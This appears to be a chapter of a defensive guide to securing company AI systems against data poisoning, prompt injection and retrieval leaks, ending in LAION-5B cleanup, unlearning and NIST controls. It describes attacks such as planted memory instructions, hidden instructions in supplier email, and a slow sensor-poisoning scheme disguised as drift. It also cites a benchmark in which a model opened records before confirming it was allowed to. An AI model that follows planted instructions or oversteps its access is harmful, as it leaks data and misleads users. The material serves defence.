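Companies are already trying to exploit the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the visitor's assistant with a prepared request, which asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests like this from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. For the manufacturer, the likely result of an engineer clicking such a button is an assistant that keeps recommending one make of bearing.

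The assistant should save a memory only after the user confirms its exact wording. Each entry should include a date and a link to the conversation and document it came from. Users should be able to see and delete their entries, as they can in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and security staff should be able to search all accounts for a planted phrase.

Deletion has to take effect wherever the assistant reads its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined five memory systems and found that entries the owner had withdrawn could still guide an assistant. The study recommends that the store filter out withdrawn entries at every read, but one of the five systems doesn't show which entries those are. An add-on tried to identify them by looking for contradictions between entries. In one test, it withheld the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe results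 from 0% to 100%. Before it buys a memory system, the manufacturer should ask whether the system shows which entries have been withdrawn.

### False rows in an example table

Some newer models for spreadsheets and databases have the same weakness. A tabular foundation model reads a table of labelled examples each time it makes a prediction, without training on them. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added a copy of the case being predicted to the example table, with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one such copy reversed 53% of one model's correct predictions and 65% of another's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Accuracy on other cases hardly changed.

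If the manufacturer used such a model to predict breakdowns, someone could add a false "healthy" row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards. The company would need to restrict who can write to the table, and to save the version of the table used for each prediction. It could also search for rows identical to the case being predicted, which would catch an exact copy but not a slightly altered one.

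### Permissions inside the search

The simplest way to build a company assistant is to give it one account that can open everything. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured the resulting leaks using three invented departments that shared 300 documents. Without permission checks, 98–100% of questions about another department's documents returned at least one forbidden passage, and applying the asking user's permissions reduced this to zero. Ninety attempts to override the rules through prompts also failed, because the system took the user's identity from the login, which a prompt could not change. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a response that took the model several seconds. Arceo and Narsing tested their own design on synthetic data, and the design assumes that every document is labeled correctly.

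Software outside the model should control what the model may read. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, opened records too early 13.9% of the time on tasks where it first had to confirm that access was allowed. A checklist reduced this to zero, but the test had only 12 such tasks, and a checklist works only if the model follows it. Separate software can refuse the request whether or not the model does.

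The search program can apply permissions during the search or remove forbidden passages afterwards. Removing them afterwards is easier to build but often leaves too few results. Suppose the program needs k passages and fetches α times as many. As *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) notes, it falls short whenever the hidden share of the fetched passages exceeds

1 − 1/α

If the system fetches 25 passages to deliver five, α is 5 and the limit is 80%. In a large store, most of the passages closest to a question about pay may well be payroll records. Arceo and Narsing found that late filtering returned every passage it should have in a store of 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000.

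Late filtering is also less secure. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it exposed restricted text in 86.1% of basic queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing to users, so the two results probably count exposure at different points. Even so, late filtering keeps restricted text from users only if that one filter works. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) adds that, under favourable conditions, an attacker could work out fragments of hidden documents from the scores of the visible ones.

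The manufacturer should therefore filter during the search and keep payroll in a separate store. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate stores as strong protection for the most sensitive material, but they duplicate documents and become hard to manage as the number of groups grows. Nobody should be able to see a passage that has no permission label. In the survey's experiment, 12.5% of documents had lost their labels, and the system treated them as open to all. Word-for-word copying of protected text reappeared in 9.4–12.5% of cases.

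### Two stores and no outgoing requests

Permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, so the manufacturer also needs to separate documents by origin. Approved internal documents go into one store, and supplier emails and web pages go into another. By default, the assistant searches only the internal store. An employee who wants it to read an outside email has to select that email.

The software should label every passage with its source, author, date and trust level, and show that label to both the employee and the model. When an internal document quotes an outside email, the quoted part should keep the email's lower trust level. Otherwise, forwarding a message would make a stranger's text trusted.

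Only a few people should be able to approve documents for the internal store, and files uploaded to a shared folder should not enter the store automatically. A second person should check changes to safety values such as torques, just as they should check changes to training data.

When an employee needs both kinds of text, for example to compare a supplier's offer with an internal budget, the software should block every outgoing channel for the rest of that conversation, including web requests, emails, and images or links in the answer. A list of approved websites isn't enough, since EchoLeak sent data out through an approved site. Displaying the answer as plain text prevents leaks through images, and the employee has to read and personally send any email the assistant drafts.

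### One question from an employee without payroll access

A shift planner with no payroll access asks, "Why did the March repair of press 4 cost so much in overtime?" These are the closest passages anywhere in the company, with invented scores:

| Passage | Similarity | Label | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| March payroll, with each technician's pay | 0.91 | Internal, payroll staff only | Never searches this store for the planner |
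| Supplier's email about the late bearing, with a hidden instruction | 0.88 | Outside, unverified | Leaves it in the outside store |
| "New overtime rules", uploaded to a shared folder by an unknown account | 0.86 | None | Never indexed it, because nobody approved it |
| Repair report for press 4 | 0.83 | Internal, approved, all production staff | Passes it to the model |
| Overtime policy, 2026 edition | 0.79 | Internal, approved, all staff | Passes it to the model |

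The software identifies the planner from the login and searches only internal documents that the planner may read. Just before the two remaining passages reach the model, the software checks the permissions again with the company's main directory, in case the planner has changed departments since the index was last updated. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends this second check because ordinary permission rules can hardly limit what a model does with text once it has received it.

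The model answers that the technicians worked two nights because the bearing arrived late, and that they get double pay for those nights under the policy. It cites both documents. It doesn't mention that it left out a payroll file, because even a file name such as "Redundancies 2027" can be confidential. The log records the question, the planner's identity, the version of each document and the reason for each decision, as *AGL-1* (2026) proposes. If the policy turns out to be wrong, staff can find everyone who received an answer based on it.

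If the planner then asks what the supplier wrote, the assistant opens the email in a new conversation with no access to internal documents and no way to send data out. The hidden instruction may still distort the summary, but it cannot make the model leak internal documents.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

The planner's answer is less complete without the supplier's email, which might have explained why the bearing was late. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that access and privacy controls commonly make such systems slower, less useful or worse at finding documents. The manufacturer can recover some of the usefulness by having a separate program copy the price, date and part number from each supplier's offer into fixed fields. The assistant can use these fields alongside internal documents because a field that accepts only a number can't contain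 an instruction, though the number may be false.

Approval also takes time. If a new safety notice waits two days for a second reader, the assistant will keep giving the old advice until then. The company could let one authorised person publish urgent notices immediately and have them checked afterwards, but anyone who took over that person's account could then publish false notices.

Permission filters can't prevent people from inferring restricted information from documents they are allowed to read. If the repair report lists 40 hours of overtime costing €2,400, the planner can work out an average of €60 an hour without seeing the payroll. Filters also can't correct permissions that were wrong from the start. A salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake in 2019 may have gone unnoticed for years, but the assistant will find it the first time anyone asks about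 pay. The manufacturer should therefore search for such files before it switches the assistant on.

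## The withdrawal of LAION-5B and the removal of bad data after training

The manufacturer can quickly delete a misfiled document from its retrieval store, but not from a model that has already learned from it. It has even less control over a dataset that other people have downloaded. LAION, the non-profit behind several of the image datasets described earlier, faced both problems in December 2023.

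### What Stanford found and how it checked

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported that LAION-5B included 1,008 links to images known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services. Developers had already used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

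The law generally forbids researchers to search for or keep images of child sexual abuse, so Thiel's team could not download the dataset to inspect it. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the team instead sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is permitted to view the material, then checked the matches. At PhotoDNA's default rate of five addresses a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team used software to choose the most suspicious links. About 30% of the links it checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number of illegal images was two to five times what he had found.

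The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from a wide range of websites, including mainstream social media. LAION had gathered the links automatically, and its filters missed the ones to these images. Nobody has shown that anyone planted the images to influence a model, but removing unlawful content raises many of the same problems as removing poisoned data.

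### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. After talks with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added to its withdrawal notice that Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation required the immediate deletion of this material.

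Publishing a corrected list was difficult. Thiel told Hendrix that the datasets were stored in systems that record every change, so deleting only the illegal links would have created a public directory of them.

LAION found a way round this and released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, on 30 August 2024. Two child protection organisations had supplied hashes of 16.2 million known images and links, and Thiel had supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in 2023 after Carlini and colleagues warned it about swapped images. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, without opening any of them. It also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated as risky, or 176 million in a stricter edition. Anyone who compares the old list with the new one therefore gets tens of millions of mostly harmless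 links, and owners of old copies can safely delete everything on that list. (The filters account for at most 176 million of the roughly 320 million entries that disappeared. A company that publishes a cleaned release should be able to explain every missing record.)

The true number could be higher than 2,236, although LAION calls that figure an upper bound and says it refutes higher estimates. The figure covers only images that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024, and exact hashes miss resized copies. However, LAION estimates that more than half of the 2,236 links were already dead.

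### Copies and models out of reach

LAION could delete its own files and ask everyone else to do the same, but it had no control over the images users had downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

The models were even harder to recall. Thiel estimated that developers had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them by further training on their own computers. He recommended that websites stop distributing models based on it without safety measures, but at the end of December 2023 he knew of no website that had removed any. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face about eight months later. This stopped new downloads from that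 page but did not affect existing copies.

Many developers would not have known whether the withdrawal affected them. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) describes the case as an extreme example of a wider problem, in which AI developers lack clear records of their training material or don't share them.

### A recovery procedure

Suppose the manufacturer learns in September that somebody at its labelling contractor falsified labels in the April delivery. It should take these steps:

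1. **Stop further use.** Engineers block the affected dataset release and pause the monthly retraining, which would otherwise carry the false labels into another model. The factory returns to the last clean failure model or to inspecting presses on a fixed schedule.
2. **Find the affected models.** Staff search the lineage records for everything built from the April delivery, directly or indirectly.
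3. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the bad records, access logs and affected models to storage that only the investigators can open. Abuse images are an exception. The company should isolate the system and contact the authorities before anyone copies, opens or deletes anything.
4. **Return to a clean version.** They take the newest signed release from before the bad delivery, check its signature and add only later data that they have verified.
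5. **Retrain** every affected model that the company still needs.
6. **Retest.** Besides overall accuracy, the engineers test the specific failure, such as breakdowns on the presses with false labels.
7. **Notify users.** Factory managers need a list of presses that the bad model called healthy, so that technicians can inspect them. Customers who received a copy of the model need instructions for replacing it.

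The lineage search might produce this result:

| Item | Built from | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Failure model, March | Dataset release 14 | No |
| Dataset release 15 | Release 14 and the April delivery | Yes |
| Failure model, May | Release 15 | Yes |
| Small model for handheld testers | Answers from the May failure model | Yes |
| Spare-parts forecast | Predictions of the May failure model | Yes |

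The last two never used the contractor's labels, so a search for the April delivery alone would miss them. NSA warns that a model compromised by bad data can compromise any model that relies on it, and advises organisations to track training data through model lineages.

Investigators rarely find every bad record at once. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even full retraining fails if some poison remains unidentified, because the new model learns the same backdoor from it. The manufacturer should therefore leave out the whole April delivery, including labels that look correct, until a second contractor has redone them. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that starts from one wrong answer and searches for the training records that caused it, so that engineers can retrain without them. The method worked against three attacks on image models.

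### Four ways to remove a record's influence

| Method | What engineers do | Is the influence gone? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Train again from the start without the bad records | Yes | Costs as much as the first training |
| Earlier checkpoint | Resume from a copy saved before the model used any of them | Yes | Saves little if the records are scattered |
| Separate shards | Retrain only the parts that used them | Yes | Can lower accuracy |
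| Approximate unlearning | Adjust the finished model | Uncertain | Tests may miss what remains |

"Yes" in the table assumes that the engineers have identified all the bad records.

Fully retraining the failure model might take one night, and the manufacturer already does it every month, so it has no reason to try a more sophisticated method. But a single training run for the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

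A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. For its assistant, the manufacturer can use the language model it downloaded before fine-tuning as a checkpoint. If the engineers have to remove a service ticket from the training data, they can return to that model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If the bad data was in the original developer's pretraining set, they would have to wait for a corrected model or choose another.

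Checkpoints from the middle of a run help less than one might expect. If training makes one pass through the data in random order, the first of k bad records appears on average after a share of

1/(k + 1)

of the run. With one bad record, the engineers can keep about half of the work. With 250, they can keep 0.4%. Most fine-tuning makes several passes, so every record appears in the first pass and the saving is smaller still. Bad data that arrived late is easier to remove, provided that the program also trained on it late.

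Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed that this kind of replay can be exact. He fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on 4,000 examples, then removed 400 of them and repeated the training from a clean checkpoint. The program left a blank in place of each removed example, so everything else happened in the same order as before. The result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without those examples. An exact match required the same software and type of hardware, and he tested the method only on single graphics processors. He also stresses that deletion can take a lot of computation, because scattered requests can force a replay of almost the whole run.

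### Training in 20 separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called SISA, which prepares for deletions by dividing the training data into shards. Engineers train a separate model on each shard, and the models vote on every answer. Each record affects only one model, so engineers who delete a record have to retrain only that model. They can also feed each shard to its model in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice, which lets them restart from the last checkpoint before the deleted record was used.

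Suppose the manufacturer divides a million records among 20 shards. If one record is bad, the engineers retrain one model on 50,000 records, or 5% of the data. If K bad records are scattered at random, each shard escapes with probability (1 − 1/20)^K, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

| Bad records | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
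| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 250 | 20.0 | 100% |

The experiments described earlier planted a backdoor with 250 documents. With that many bad records, the chance that at least one of the 20 shards contains none of them is about 0.005%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three times as many deletions as shards. They designed SISA to handle people's requests that a company erase their data, and say they did not consider poisoning.

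The engineers again have to retrain only one model if all 250 bad records came from one contractor whose labels fill a single shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea by grouping records by how likely their owners were to request deletion. This reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. For the manufacturer, grouping by supplier would also let the other 19 models outvote one trained on false labels.

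Sharding works best for simple tasks with plenty of data. On two simple datasets, 20 shards with 50 slices each made deletion 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced such losses considerably. Accuracy could fall similarly on the manufacturer's logs, because breakdowns are rare. If the logs record 100 breakdowns, each of the 20 models would train on about five. Counting votes for "healthy" or "failing soon" is also much easier than combining 20 written answers from an assistant.

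### Approximate unlearning

Some approximate methods briefly continue training on the good data. Others reverse the adjustments that the bad records would produce, or retrain only the last few layers of the network.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2 models that judged whether film reviews were positive. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records, which made the task easier than it would be after a real attack, and allowed it up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. No method removed every type of poison.

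In one test, 750 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. Continuing to train on clean images raised accuracy to 87.7%, while reversing the adjustments made in training left it at 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. Continued training usually failed against poison designed to change the answer for a few chosen images, and a company that checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed.

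Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned records move a model's weights further than ordinary records do, and in a direction that clean examples barely affect. They found support for this in much simpler models. Their hypothesis might help explain why clean training weakens some backdoors only slowly.

Researchers usually check unlearning with membership inference, and by that test most of the methods seemed to have worked. For a more sensitive check, the team added faint random noise to some examples before training and recorded it. After unlearning, the team could still detect the noise's influence on the models. The manufacturer could mark a few hundred of its own records this way, but only before training, and it would have to confirm that the marks did no harm.

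Later work has not overturned these results. *MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing poison from an image classifier varied significantly with the type of attack and its settings. *Position* (2026) concludes that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour, but bases this on the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that the standard benchmarks for language models can give a false sense of progress. Abdullah X cites 2025 experiments in which models quickly regained behaviour they had apparently forgotten.

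Schoepf and Foster have made some progress on a narrower problem, where the defender has found only part of the poisoned data. Their method reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the method it was based on. For now, the manufacturer could use approximate unlearning as a stopgap while it properly retrains the model, with a person checking the model's warnings, but should not rely on it as the final repair.

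### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators can require a company to delete a model as well as the data used to train it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a settlement with Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures from its photo-storage app to develop face recognition. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about the feature and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

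Under such an order, removing individual photos from a model is not enough, however well the method works. The company's main protection is then its record of data lineage, which can show which models were never trained on the disputed data. A company that trained every product on one undivided pool of data would have no models to exempt.

The Hamburg commissioner's advice to LAION concerned abuse images in a dataset and did not address models trained on them. A request to erase personal data under Article 17 may also require changes to a model, depending on the case, and Abdullah X leaves open which technical method would satisfy the law. The manufacturer's lawyers should settle this before the first request arrives, because the answer determines which checkpoints the engineers have to keep.

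### What to record before training

LAION could clean its dataset safely because it had computed image hashes a year earlier for a different purpose. Most of the methods above depend on similar preparation, and nobody can add the missing records afterwards. Before and during each training run, the manufacturer should save:

- the signed dataset release, with an identifier and source for every record;
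- the training code, settings and software versions, and the type of hardware;
- the order in which the program used the records, and the random seeds (the starting values for its random choices);
- checkpoints, including one from before the newest data;
- the test results, and a list of every model, dataset and customer that received something from the finished model.

The logs take up little space. Abdullah X's system writes 32 bytes for each small batch of examples, plus a list of the examples' identifiers. A run with 100,000 batches would need 3.2 megabytes, plus the list of identifiers.

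Checkpoints are larger because resuming training exactly requires the weights and usually two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, an assistant with eight billion parameters needs 96 gigabytes per checkpoint. Twelve monthly checkpoints would fill about 1.2 terabytes and cost about $26 a month to store, at the cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted some years ago. Sharding can be far more expensive. Twenty shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 checkpoints, which would cost about $2,200 a month to store for models of the same size, but less than a dollar for a failure model with a million parameters.

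The company can keep old dataset releases without storing a full copy of each one. Most records stay the same from month to month, so it can store each record once and keep a list of record identifiers for every release.

If a customer's ticket has to be erased, any old checkpoint trained on it may still contain traces of it, and so may the backups. The engineers should delete those checkpoints and backups once the replacement model has passed its tests, unless investigators need them as evidence. They can keep the ticket's identifier, which is all they need to leave the ticket's place blank during exact replay.

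## Writing the changes into security rules: the NIST control overlays

Saving checkpoints and random seeds before each training run protects the manufacturer only if somebody does it every month, even when the engineer who suggested it is away. Companies make a practice last by writing it down as a rule, assigning it to a named person and deciding how an auditor will check it.

### Controls, baselines and overlays

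Security specialists call such a rule a control. The best-known collection is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, which covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans for weaknesses. Some also have enhancements, which add more specific requirements.

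No organisation needs every control in the catalogue, so NIST publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would do limited, serious or catastrophic harm. An overlay adapts the controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in the values that the controls leave blank. One existing overlay covers industrial control systems, and NIST intends it for every industrial sector. The manufacturer could use this overlay to protect the computers that run its presses, but the manufacturer also needs rules for the model that learns from the presses' readings.

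NIST decided against a single overlay for all AI because it saw a greater need for detailed rules for particular types of system. This seems sensible, since a system that predicts breakdowns and a chatbot have different inputs and attackers.

### Five planned volumes and a missed timetable

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first AI overlay, for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive systems. It plans five volumes:

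- an overview of the method;
- Volume A, on predictive AI;
- Volume B, on generative AI;
- Volume C, for AI developers;
- Volume D, on AI agents working alone or in groups.

To write each overlay, NIST starts with the attacks in its taxonomy, finds the controls that counter them, marks those an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the type of AI. It assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme and has the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay covers only what AI adds. A company that has never reviewed its administrator accounts would lack some of the groundwork the overlay assumes. NIST asked reviewers about this assumption and says it will revisit it.

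The outline set a June 2026 deadline for drafts of the first two volumes. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the responsible group at NIST, expected the predictive draft that summer and the agent draft by early autumn. NIST still planned in May to finish the guidance by 2027. However, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, offers only the January outline.

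The October update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September requires US federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep their titles, so anyone searching for the overlays should try both names. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next attack taxonomy, which concentrates on agents. The outline refers to attack codes from the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise those references.

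The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for the final text. NIST says the overlays are voluntary and that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

### Six controls for the failure model

One of the two examples in the outline closely resembles the manufacturer's failure model. In that example, software analyses sensor data, predicts failures and automatically issues work orders. The company then updates the model with the maintenance that the machines actually needed.

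The table below covers six controls for this example. NIST has written guidance for least privilege and monitoring, but has so far only named the other four. The revised rules for those four are therefore based on the incidents and experiments described earlier.

| Control | Old rule | Revised rule | Responsible | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Employees get only the access their jobs require | Every program also has its own account, limited to named datasets and models | Security manager | A list of accounts and rights; a failed attempt to change a label from the training program's account |
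| Change restriction (CM-05) | Only administrators may change production software | The same limit covers data, labels, settings and model files, and a second person approves each change | Production data manager | Ten changes picked at random from the log, each with a separate approval |
| Provenance (SR-04) | Purchasing keeps a list of equipment suppliers | Each batch has a record of its sensors, labeller and edits, and each model has a list of its dataset releases | Lead data engineer | A trace from one model back to its sensors, and from one sensor forward to every model |
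| Integrity checking (SI-07) | Security software checks program files for unauthorised changes | The training program also checks the dataset's signature and hashes, and stops if they fail | Lead machine-learning engineer | A test in which somebody altered one label in a copy and training stopped |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Forms reject letters in a number field | The log accepts only registered sensors, one format, fixed units and physically possible values | Control-systems engineer | Rejected test readings from an unknown sensor and in the wrong units |
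| Monitoring (SI-04, enhancement 2) | Software watches logins and network traffic | It also watches access to datasets and changes in readings and predictions | Security analyst, with a maintenance engineer | Recent alerts, with the time of each response and the cause that staff found |

To apply least privilege, NIST asks organisations to consider giving each training pipeline, deployed model and monitoring program its own account. If the cleaning script and the training program share an account, nobody can tell from the log which of them altered a label. NIST also expects permissions to change over a model's life, so the labelling contractor's access should end when the manufacturer accepts the labels. The deployed model needs permission to create a work order, but it should not be able to cancel a scheduled inspection, because one false "healthy" prediction could then remove the human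 check that would have caught it.

Change restriction has to cover label definitions as well as files, so changing a definition should need the same two approvals as changing the labels themselves. Suppose "failed soon after" applies to readings from the 14 days before a breakdown. If an engineer shortens this to seven days, every reading from days eight to 14 becomes "healthy", although nobody has touched a sensor log. NIST warns in its guidance on a related control, impact analysis, that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. In an emergency, one person could still return the factory to an earlier approved model, because this introduces nothing new.

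Provenance is harder to record for maintenance results than for sensor readings. When the model warns of a breakdown and a technician replaces the bearing in time, the press doesn't fail. If the system then records "no breakdown", the next model is trained to treat the warning as a false alarm. The technician has to inspect the removed bearing and record its condition, and the company should treat this record as training data. NSA likewise advises organisations to protect new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data.

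If an integrity check stops training, the factory needs a rule for what to do next. It can keep using the last approved model for a month, but after two missed updates it might return to inspecting presses on a fixed schedule. Input validation will reject a bearing temperature of 4,000 degrees, but it will accept a dishonest supplier's false reading of 60 degrees because that temperature is within the normal range.

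For monitoring, NIST wants automated tools to track all activity around the datasets and the deployed model, and to alert staff according to severity. The guidance mentions poisoning, but its only attack code is from the group for extracting information. The final version should probably correct this, since a reader who searches the overlay for poisoning codes would miss the control.

A written policy is the weakest evidence in all six cases, because it doesn't show that anyone follows it. The failed attempt to change a label is much stronger evidence. The person who runs a control should not be the only one who checks it. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI that has a separate part on internal audit and independent challenge. A mid-sized manufacturer without an audit department could ask an engineer from another site to spend a day on these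 tests.

### Slow attacks that look like drift

When the monitoring software raises an alert, somebody has to decide what caused it. NSA's 2025 guide gives the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This assumes that intruders often want a large effect quickly, which may be true of somebody who expects to lose access within days, but a vendor who services the sensors remotely can take years to carry out an attack.

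Suppose healthy presses vibrate at 2.0 millimetres per second and presses close to a breakdown reach 4.0. Someone with access to the sensors adds 0.1 to the readings from healthy presses in the first month, 0.2 in the second, and so on. The engineers retrain the failure model every month on the newest logs, so it gradually learns to classify higher readings as normal.

| Month | Reported average, healthy presses | Change from the previous month | Change from a fixed reference |
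|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | | |
| 1 | 2.1 | +5.0% | +5% |
| 3 | 2.3 | +4.5% | +15% |
| 6 | 2.6 | +4.0% | +30% |
| 12 | 3.2 | +3.2% | +60% |
| 18 | 3.8 | +2.7% | +90% |

An alarm set to go off when the average moves more than 10% from the previous month never does, because the monthly change stays below that threshold and shrinks over time. After 18 months, the model can barely distinguish a worn press at 4.0 from a healthy one. Staff who noticed the trend and followed the guide's rule of thumb would probably call it drift. The attack depends on the usual remedy for drift, which is to retrain the model on current data.

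An alarm that compares each month with a fixed reference fires in month 3. It can't identify the cause, because ageing presses might also vibrate more. A technician can check whether the presses have changed by measuring the vibration with a handheld meter. If the meter shows 2.0 while the log shows 2.3, the fault is in a sensor or somewhere between the sensor and the log. The provenance records may show that all the affected sensors share one vendor or one software update. This doesn't prove intent, since a faulty update could have the same effect.

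The rule also fails in the other direction, because an abrupt change can happen without malicious intent. If a replacement sensor reported inches instead of millimetres, the reading would drop from 2.0 to 0.08 overnight.

The fixed reference needs protection too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that comparing live results with historical data is useless if somebody has poisoned the historical data. The manufacturer should keep the reference in a signed release and require two approvals to replace it. Engineers will sometimes have good reason to replace it, for example after fitting new bearings. But if they reset it whenever the alarm becomes annoying, an attacker can wait for a reset that includes poisoned data in the new reference.

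The speed of a change therefore helps staff decide how quickly to respond, but it is weak evidence of the cause. Until they find the cause, the manufacturer should leave the affected sensors out of the monthly retraining.

### Job applications and other data from strangers

In NIST's second example, a company uses a model to scan job applications, predict which candidates will succeed and do the first screening. The company updates the model after interviews and hires. The same controls apply, but several need different rules because anyone can write the applications the model reads.

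The manufacturer can restrict its log to registered sensors, but an employer needs to accept applications from people it doesn't know. It can still limit the file format and open each file on an isolated machine. It can also remove instructions hidden in white text by passing only the visible text to the model. Provenance records can show when a CV arrived and through which website, but not whether the name on it is real.

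A company also can't check a CV with a handheld meter. An interviewer can check the claims of candidates who pass the screening, but the company never meets the candidates the model rejects, so it never learns which rejections were mistakes. It could have a person read a small random sample of the rejected applications. A 2% sample of 1,000 rejections is 20 applications.

The choice of training labels matters even more. Someone who sends 500 fake applications has little influence on the next model if the company retrains only on candidates it has interviewed. But if the company also counts every rejection as an example of a bad candidate, all 500 become training data. An attacker could then copy wording typical of one university's graduates into hopeless applications to train the model to score those graduates lower.

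NIST's list for the overlay includes privacy controls on consent and special categories of personal data. A recruitment system may need both, but they are unnecessary for vibration logs.

### Data duties in the EU AI Act

European law also treats the two examples differently. Under the EU's AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk. A model that only schedules press repairs probably isn't, but it might be if workers' safety depends on it, so the manufacturer's lawyers should check.

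Article 10 sets the data duties for high-risk systems built by training a model. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must manage how it collects, labels, cleans and updates the data, and know where the data came from. It must also look for gaps and biases that could harm people. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

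Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system continues to learn after release, they must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs become its future training data, as with the recruitment model that learns from its own rejections.

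The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed companies' high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Neither article requires a particular hash, signature or filter. A provider that can trace each model to its data and show its test results will have much of the evidence it needs, but following a voluntary US overlay doesn't by itself establish compliance with the European law.

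### Two joint government guides

Two groups of security agencies have published advice that is less formal than a control catalogue and easier to read. NSA and two other US agencies wrote the guide of May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Check integrity with hashes during storage and transfer.
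3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Use certified storage devices.
8. Apply privacy techniques such as masking and differential privacy.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

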